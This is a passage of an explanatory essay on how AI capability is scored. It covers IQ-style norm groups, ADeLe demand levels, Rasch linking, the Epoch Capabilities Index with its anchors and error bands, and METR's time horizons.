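Publishers of IQ tests also choose items that separate strong test-takers from weak ones, but their population stays nearly the same, so 15 points always represents about the same rarity. Among AI models, 15 points doesn't represent a fixed rarity or a fixed amount of ability.

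### Fixing the norm group in time

One remedy is for a group of developers to choose 50 models as a permanent reference group, with their mean set to 100 and their standard deviation to 15. The model from the earlier example would then keep its score of 115 however good later models became. But 100 would gradually stop meaning "average", as it does when human norms become outdated. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs only two anchor models to fix its scale.

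A frozen panel works less well on new benchmarks. On the old benchmark, a perfect score corresponds to 160. If a new benchmark is so hard that the panel averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scores 40% gets a deviation score of 685. The panel's scores vary too little at that level to provide a meaningful unit. Developers also retire old models, which then can't be tested on new benchmarks. A panel of openly available models would avoid this, because anyone can keep a copy, but somebody would still have to run the tests for years. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its documentation.

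The alternative is to use a new norm group for each date, much as IQ tests compare children with others of their own age. A leaderboard could report that a model scored 115 against the best model from each of 15 developers in June 2026. Counting each developer once limits the influence of near-copies and rapid releases. With 15 members, however, the norm group's mean has an error band of about ±8 points. Dated scores would help a buyer judge whether a model is competitive now, but they could not show how much models had improved over time.

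### ADeLe's demand levels

A criterion-referenced score doesn't need a norm group, because it describes the tasks a model can do. Zhou and colleagues built such a system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+".

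For the knowledge scales, the levels correspond roughly to stages of education. The team compared these with statistics on how many people reach each stage and settled on a rule of thumb:

| Level | Stage of education | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | About 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | About 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | About 1 in 1,000 |
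| 5 | Graduate | About 1 in 10,000 |

They then extended the rule to all the other scales. So ADeLe does refer to a human population, but an imagined one, since nobody gave the questions to a representative sample of people. Some of the figures look doubtful. One implies that only one adult in ten can answer a typical middle-school question, and the real share is surely higher.

GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the levels. It read a written description of each scale, with three example questions per level, and rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five team members rated 900 cases, with three people rating each case, and discussed their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 is usually considered good, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. This shows that people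 and GPT-4o understand the descriptions in similar ways, but not that one person in 1,000 can answer a level-4 question.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. ADeLe estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand exceeds the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and its accuracy on the questions for that scale was 62%. If someone added many copies of the level-5 questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Testing another model wouldn't change Llama's ability either.

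The levels also predict success on individual questions. The team trained a simple program to use the demand levels and the chance of guessing correctly to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They scored its predictions with AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The program reached 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model did equally well on familiar benchmarks but worse on new tasks (0.79). It also needed 300 hours of training on a specialised chip, while ADeLe's program took four seconds on a laptop processor.

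These are good results for a scale that doesn't depend on which models are compared, and they hold whether or not the human percentages are right. The approach has two limitations as a long-term yardstick. First, the levels depend on GPT-4o, so a newer model might rate the same questions differently. Second, the scales have no upper limit, but the questions only go up to level 5. The best models of early 2025 still got many level-5 questions right, so their estimated abilities were above 5. The fitted curves also assume a success rate of zero at level 20, and this assumption carries half of the total weight. It would matter even more for today's stronger models unless someone added harder questions.

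Zhou and colleagues go further and treat the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, also calls its scales "absolute". The evidence supports the order of the levels much better than the ratios. People who could answer a level 6 question are 1,000 times rarer than those who could answer a level 3 question, by the rule of thumb, so describing level 6 as "twice" as demanding depends on the choice of units.

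### Linking tests through shared questions

A psychometrician could object that much of this worry about norm groups is unnecessary. Test publishers routinely link an old test to a new one by including some of the same items in both, and this doesn't require a random sample of test-takers. The theory behind it is item response theory, which estimates the test-takers' abilities and the items' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

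P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a test-taker answers exactly one of two questions, i and j, correctly. The odds that it was i are

P(i right, j wrong) / P(j right, i wrong) = e^(difficulty of j − difficulty of i)

The test-taker's ability has cancelled out. If 90 models get only question i right and 30 get only question j right, then question j is harder than question i by ln(90/30), or about 1.1 units. These 120 models don't need to be typical of any larger group. Once an analyst knows the difficulties, a new model can take any of the questions and get a score on the same scale.

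Stanford CRFM tried this with 183 models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. The Rasch model's predictions of whether a model would answer a question correctly had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out results. The team then placed Llama 3.1 8B on the scale for one dataset, without having used its results to estimate the question difficulties. Choosing each question to suit the model's estimated ability gave a more accurate score than choosing questions at random.

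If the difficulties stay fixed, new releases and their timing don't affect old scores, so an unchanged model can't fall from 115 to 91. The lack of an agreed population also matters much less. Near-copies are still a problem, because if most of the 90 models belong to one family, the estimate of 1.1 units is less certain than it seems.

The cancellation works only if the same questions are hard for every model, and ADeLe's results suggest that this is only partly true. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step mainly improved logic, mathematics and understanding of other minds. Different questions will therefore be hard for a large older model and a small reasoning model. The questions must also separate strong from weak models equally sharply. Many versions of item response theory, including Epoch's, drop that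 requirement, so abilities no longer cancel exactly.

Leaked questions are a more practical danger. Suppose a new model should get 14 of 20 equally difficult shared questions right, but gets 19 because the answers were in its training data. Its estimated ability rises from ln(14/6) to ln(19/1), an increase of 2.1 units, and the new questions all look 2.1 units harder than they are. Adding more new questions wouldn't correct this. Even without leaks, linking over a wide range is difficult. Lewis notes that when school tests link one year group to the next, the choice of method can determine whether children's progress seems to speed up or slow down.

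Linking also can't show where a model stands relative to a norm group, as an IQ score does for a person. It can place one model 1.1 units above another without showing whether either is exceptional. Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions, and that equal steps on it may not be equal steps in the ability people care about. Whoever builds the scale also has to choose its zero and, if questions differ in how sharply they separate models, its unit, because both are then arbitrary.

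## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a scale fixed by two models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. On 1 September 2026, scores ranged from 54, for a small model from 2023, to 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores look like IQs, but people use them to say that AI progress has sped up. That claim makes sense only if a ten-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, which is a stronger assumption than psychologists make about IQ.

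### One curve for every benchmark

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. For each pair, the method assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models get better. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

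Epoch AI illustrates the slope with the benchmarks ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests programming on unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

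Near 50%, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. A score that is 5 percentage points too low by chance would make a model look 2.5 ECI points weaker on WeirdML, but only one point weaker on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes it more precise, but only over a short range. At an ECI of 169, the equation predicts 99% on ARC-AGI and 87% on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI can no longer help distinguish models at that level.

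Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, so a model that has never been tested on ARC-AGI still gets a comparable score. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are.

The equation also assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit this is false, but they chose it because it was the simplest version to try. Some of the equation's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

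### Where the zero and the unit come from

The benchmark results can't fix the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 50 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. The scores also stay the same if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved, because α(C − D) doesn't change.

Somebody therefore has to make two arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues gave an old common-sense benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch now gives these two models fixed scores of 130 and 150, much as Celsius gave fixed values to the freezing and boiling points of water. The old scores convert roughly as follows:

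ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51 on the old scale, which converts to 146.7 on the new one. In Epoch's September table, which uses more data, it scores 147.1. Zero on the old scale converts to about 87, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80 in any useful sense.

Other conventions would work equally well. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, adapts Epoch's method but uses only one anchor model, Kimi K2.7, which it sets at zero. The size of a point comes from the curve, with ten points for each unit of log-odds.

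An ECI of 150 means that a model is level with GPT-5. It doesn't indicate how rare that level is, as an IQ of 150 does, which only about one person in 2,300 reaches. An ECI of 100 is the score of MPT-30B, a model from 2023, rather than the average, and most models in the table score well above it. Unlike a deviation score, an ECI changes when other models are added only if they alter the estimates for the benchmarks or the anchors.

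Those changes can still matter at the top of the index. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can move even if nobody has retested it. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, their scores were 169 and 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

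### Why two models have no error band

To get error bands, Epoch fits the equation with Bayesian software. It starts with wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and uses no information about a model's release date, developer or computing power. The software also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s is the noise at a score of 50%, then

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

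This has the same form as the standard error of a percentage. Before seeing the data, Epoch assumes that s is typically around 0.1, which is as noisy as a test with 25 questions. Most benchmarks have far more questions, but this noise also covers differences in test setup and models that are unusually good or bad at one subject.

The software then produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's published score is its average across the sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchors have no interval because their scores are the same in every set.

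Epoch is still uncertain about GPT-5's capability, but the rescaling passes the uncertainty about the anchors on to all the other models. If the gap between the anchors is really 10% larger, in raw units, than the best estimate, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 12.5 points to 11.3, even though Fable 5's own results haven't changed. The error grows with a model's distance from the anchors.

Epoch AI's September table fits this pattern. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, is right next to an anchor, and its interval is only 2.3 points wide. Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, and LLaMA-7B's, at a score of 96, is 17.8. Older models also have fewer informative results, which accounts for part of the width. These intervals apparently come from an earlier resampling method, not the Bayesian one, but the anchors' intervals are blank for the same reason.

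### Whether the index can separate the leading models

These were the leaders on 1 September, along with a few others for comparison:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
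| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |

The index can't separate the first four models. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and the margin of error for that difference would be about ±4.4 if their errors were independent. The errors are correlated because both models are above the anchors, so a stretched scale would move their scores together. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the margin would be ±1.4, which is larger than the gap. The index does separate Fable 5 from Kimi K3 and from the best model of nine months earlier.

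These are 90% intervals, too. The 95% bands that psychologists usually report would be about a fifth wider.

In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, while Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 had 166. Mantell and Stewart gave no intervals. If the intervals were about as wide as September's, the one-point gap would be well within the margin of error, and the three-point gap might be. The equation predicts that a model at 169 would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on WeirdML than one at 168.

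Models that tie on the general index can also differ clearly in particular subjects. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. Lee reported that when GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, it scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. An employer could not have learned this from the index, because nobody has worked out what ECI such a job requires.

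### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. It also says that the steepness of a trend means nothing by itself, but that a change in steepness indicates faster or slower progress.

Gregory Lewis disputes this in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that the logistic curve creates the distances between models, just as the normal curve creates the distances between IQs.

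Suppose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 27% on an imaginary benchmark, a later model scores 73%, and GPT-5 scores 95%. The logistic curve turns a score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives about −1, 1 and 3, so the later model is about halfway between the anchors. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the later model would be about two-thirds of the way, having covered 46 of the 68 percentage points between the anchors.

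| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| ECI with logistic curve | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| ECI with straight line | 130 | 143.5 | 150 |

The logistic curve and the straight line put the three models in the same order. But if the models came out a year apart, progress was steady under the logistic curve, while its speed halved under the straight line.

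The two anchors don't determine which scale is right. Two thermometers that contain different liquids can agree at two fixed points and give different readings in between, because liquids don't expand evenly. Physicists eventually had a theory of heat they could use to decide which thermometer to trust, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability.

The benchmark data don't settle it either. Ho and colleagues fitted both a logistic curve and a "clipped" straight line, which stops at 0% and 100%. According to Lewis, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%. Ho and colleagues had started from the idea that scores rise roughly in a straight line, and adopted the logistic curve as a smoother version.

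In principle, enough data could show which curve fits better. Chess organisations replaced a normal curve with a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, similar evidence would come from scores near 0% and 100%, where benchmarks are least reliable and a few faulty questions could easily affect the results more than the shape of the curve does.

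The dispute is older than AI. The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that his field assumes mental abilities have a quantitative structure instead of testing whether they do. Lewis also describes a puzzle from Michell about better tests. If ten benchmarks were so decisive that every model above a benchmark's difficulty scored 100% and every model below it scored zero, they would sort the models into a perfect order but give no information about the distances between them. So the distances on the index come entirely from partial scores and would disappear with sharper tests.

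Partial scores may be more useful than this suggests. A score of 60% carries more information than a pass alone, and it is reasonable to use that information if it reflects the model's ability and not just noise in the test.

### Rasch and Mokken

The Rasch model would give distances between scores a firmer basis, because a given step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item. On the ECI, the multiplier depends on the benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of a right answer by 2.2 (e^0.8) on WeirdML and by 8.2 (e^2.1) on ARC-AGI.

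Epoch could try to build a Rasch version by keeping only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but it would have to throw out a lot of data. It would also need a separate check that the scale works, since benchmarks chosen because they fit the Rasch model could hardly count as evidence for it. Even then, few people would say that an AI model with 1,000 times the odds of answering programming questions correctly is 1,000 times better at programming.

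Rasch scores in *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results from AI agents, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models, even though the two used different mixes of benchmarks. But a rank correlation ignores the distances between scores, so this result isn't evidence for either side.

Mokken scaling instead lets each benchmark have its own curve, of any shape, as long as scores never fall when capability rises. This is more realistic, since there is no particular reason for every benchmark to follow the same S-shape, but it gives only the order of the models.

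To see why, take any rule g that stretches the scale without changing the order, and replace each capability C with g(C). If a benchmark's old curve was f, give it the new curve f(g⁻¹(x)), which undoes the stretching before applying f. Every predicted score stays exactly the same. For example, g could double for every ten ECI points:

| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

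The three steps are equal on the ECI, but on the stretched scale the last is four times the first. If every benchmark's curve had to be logistic, with a slope that could vary, the ECI would fit the data better, because the stretched scale requires curves that aren't logistic. Without that restriction, both scales fit the data equally well.

The index sits between these two approaches. Lewis thinks this gives it the drawbacks of both, since a step has no fixed meaning in odds and the distances still depend on the assumed curve. That seems a little harsh, because a compromise that can use nearly all the available benchmarks is worth having if readers treat the distances as approximate.

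### The jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Calling two steps "equally impressive" is a claim about people as well as models, so people's reactions are some evidence. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in the original study the second step was possibly twice as large as the first.

Ho and colleagues offered two explanations. More notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, so people saw the progress in smaller steps. The data on early models were also sparse, which made those models' scores unreliable. Epoch's standard index now starts in 2023, which leaves out GPT-3.

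Both explanations are plausible, but they also show how hard the claim is to test. This case counts against the claim if "impressive" refers to what people feel, but no case could count against it if the word just means a larger gain in ECI. Lewis's own explanation is that the sizes of the gains come from the modelling assumptions, so nobody should expect them to match people's impressions.

### Pooling benchmarks doesn't remove the distortion

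Combining dozens of benchmarks may not solve the problem. Lizka Vaintrob, whom Lewis cites, argued in February 2026 that the peculiarities of each benchmark may not average out.

Vaintrob compares a benchmark to a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of a figure and shrinks others. If a new model solves 60 more FrontierMath problems than the last one, its score rises by 20 percentage points, whether it is much better at mathematics in general or has learned one technique that 60 similar problems require. To tell which, someone has to look at the problems it solved.

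An index would cancel these distortions if they were independent, but benchmark makers all want tasks that separate current models, so their benchmarks tend to stretch the same part of the scale. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be equivalent to only about three independent ones.

Vaintrob still accepts benchmarks as a rough way to rank models. To judge how much better a new model is, Vaintrob recommends tracking specific milestones or comparing samples of the models' work side by side. This is sensible for a single comparison but seems impractical for 200 models over three years.

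### What survives a different curve

Lewis, one of the critics, found that replacing each ECI score with the model's rank barely changes the overall picture, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. A different curve would alter small details, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 was larger than the one from o3 to o3-pro, but the broad rise would remain. The rise would remain partly because most models have some scores in the middle range, where a logistic curve is close to a straight line.

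A correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence that two scales match on changes in the speed of progress. Suppose that models arrive evenly over four years and that capability rises by 6 points a year in the first two years and 14 in the last two. Suppose also that the same models improve at a constant rate on a rival scale. The two scales correlate at 0.98, even though the rate of progress more than doubles on only one of them.

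Researchers can also check trend claims against outside measures. Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's time horizons, which measure how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Their scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at the index's launch.

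This is good evidence that the index tracks something beyond its own benchmarks, but it doesn't show which scale is linear. If time horizons double every five points, then going from 150 to 160 adds four times as many hours as going from 140 to 150. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), not tying the scale to anything external lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

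*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, uses a threshold of 12 ECI points in one of its analyses. It also sets equivalent thresholds on two other scales, 94.7 points on Arena and 5 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. It matches them by percentile, which requires only rank order. A conclusion that holds on all three scales is unlikely to depend on Epoch's choice of curve.

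Some claims about time depend only on the order of the scores. In October, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Mantell and Stewart concluded that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Any scale that ranked the models in the same order would give the same estimate, although the two-point gap to GPT-5.5 could be noise.

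By contrast, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on the same version. That estimate depends on the scale, because it extends a straight line past the earlier models, and a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

### Claims that progress has accelerated

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Epoch AI, which reports that, among models that set a record on release, those without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 ECI points a year and reasoning models, which began with o1 in September 2024, improved by 14. The trend has predicted later scores fairly well. Extended to late October 2026, it put the next record at about 167 (90% interval 164 to 173), and the leading models at that time scored 169. This doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal, because a regular trend on a stretched scale would have been just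 as predictable.

Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The index's measure of "general capability" may therefore have shifted towards the new models' strengths. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as he would expect if this had happened.

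Lewis acknowledges that it is also what one would expect if designers had written sharper tests and the index had correctly allowed for this. Among other measures, time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks show an acceleration at about the same time, and only WeirdML doesn't. Epoch can point to the first two as independent support. Lewis replies that both moved from older tests to newer, harder ones at about that time, so they could share the index's distortion.

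A direct test would be to refit the index with several curves and recompute the two rates each time. A ratio that stayed near 2.3 would deserve much more confidence than one that ranged from 1 to 3.

Anthropic has used a similar ratio in a safety assessment. In April 2026, it included results from its internal version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks). A day after publication, Anthropic (2026) changed the index's name in the card so that readers wouldn't confuse it with Epoch's public leaderboard. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. The internal scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

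Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up, which could be a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for earlier models.

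The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the arbitrary zero and unit, because different anchors would multiply both slopes by the same number. It does depend on the choice of curve, which can stretch one part of the scale more than another. If the curve stretched the part after the breakpoint by 50%, a true ratio of 1.24 would appear as 1.86, and a measured ratio of 4.3 would correspond to a true one of about 2.9. A distortion of that size could therefore explain most of the smallest estimate but not the largest.

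The top models' scores on the public index are uncertain by about 3 points either way. If the last model in a three-month period scores 3 points too high, the slope between the period's first and last models rises by 12 points a year, nearly doubling a normal rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's hundreds of benchmarks may make its scores more precise, but a bend that appears with the newest model still depends heavily on that model's result.

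When Anthropic also varied the data and the method, the size of the bend changed a lot, but the bend remained. Anthropic attributed it to particular advances that human researchers had made without much help from AI. That explanation relies on Anthropic's knowledge of how it built the model, which outsiders can't check from the scores. Even a perfect interval scale would show only that progress had sped up, not whether people or AI systems were responsible.

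## METR's time horizon: a scale in hours with wide error bands

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, scores them in hours, a more familiar unit than the points on Epoch's index, where a score of 150 means little to anyone who hasn't read about it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

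### From timed tasks to a horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours has a length of two hours. Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The model's own speed doesn't count. (Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.)

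Alexander Barry explains the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that METR published in March 2026. For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of a measured time in place of an estimated difficulty. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time follows from the same two numbers:

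80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a β of 0.6. The model should complete 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour ones. At this slope, a success rate five percentage points higher on tasks of around 12 hours would raise h to almost 17 hours.

A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that, in METR's data as a whole, 83% of model-task pairs had the same result on every attempt. METR therefore needs more tasks,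 because running the models more often on the same ones would add little information.

### The bootstrap and its bands

METR gets its error band by bootstrapping. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and the software repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw families at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each family in the same way, then attempts at each task.
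3. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. Drawing whole task families accounts for the tendency of similar tasks to have similar results, as clustering does for question benchmarks. METR also gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% band |
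|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The top of the error band for Opus 4.5 is 11 times the bottom, a gap of three and a half doublings. Even if horizons double every four months, that gap is more than a year of progress. METR's Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

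The error bands of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap. If the errors were independent, the band for the ratio of the two horizons would run from below 1 to more than 10. The real band is narrower because both models took mostly the same tasks, but METR resamples separately for each model, so its published bands don't show how much narrower. Using the same resampled tasks for both models would give a band for the ratio that accounts for this overlap in tasks.

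### The 16-hour ceiling and the November 2026 suite

The upper limits are so high because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate would drop below 50%. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it reported Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. Reporting a lower bound is much better than reporting an exact score above the test's ceiling, such as an IQ of 150 on a test that stops at 145.

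In January, METR (2026) had already tried to raise the ceiling by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 models' horizons, which changed somewhat although the models had not, much as IQs change when a publisher renorms a test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated too.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a second attempt, with results for much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's summary that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to that summary, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

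Faisal's article gives no error band for the working-week figure, even though most human times in the new suite are estimates. Few people will spend weeks on a test task. In the older suite, Barry found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. At that accuracy, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Independent errors would partly cancel across many tasks, but if experts tend to overestimate long projects, every long horizon will be too high.

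Some of the new tasks have no score in hours. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". These grades are purely ordinal, which seems right for work that only people can judge.

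### Modelling choices

Barry's March note came after METR had found a mistake in its own curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so Barry checked what other reasonable choices would do:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different draw of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps −30%, anything from 0 to −60% possible |
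| A different curve | Up to −35% for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | −40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | −10% to −15% for recent models |
| Dropping the family weights or the shortest tasks | Less than 10% |

The strangest effect comes from the curve, which can raise a model's horizon when the model fails very short tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on very short ones, but models occasionally fail even those. The software then flattens the whole curve to make these failures less improbable. Because there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the other end, the 50% point moves toward longer tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon therefore isn't fully reliable even as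 a ranking, since a model that does strictly better can get a lower score.

Barry also tried a curve with one slope shared by all models. It predicted results on held-out tasks best and gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of just over eight hours.

Errors in the human times push the horizon estimate up, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those whose times are overestimates. Very high IQ scores tend to be too high for the same reason. Barry corrects for this by adding more noise to the times, recording how the horizon changes and extrapolating back to no noise. After this correction, four different curves give Opus 4.6 a horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, all inside METR's published band. Barry warns against relying on these figures, but they suggest that 12 hours was too high.

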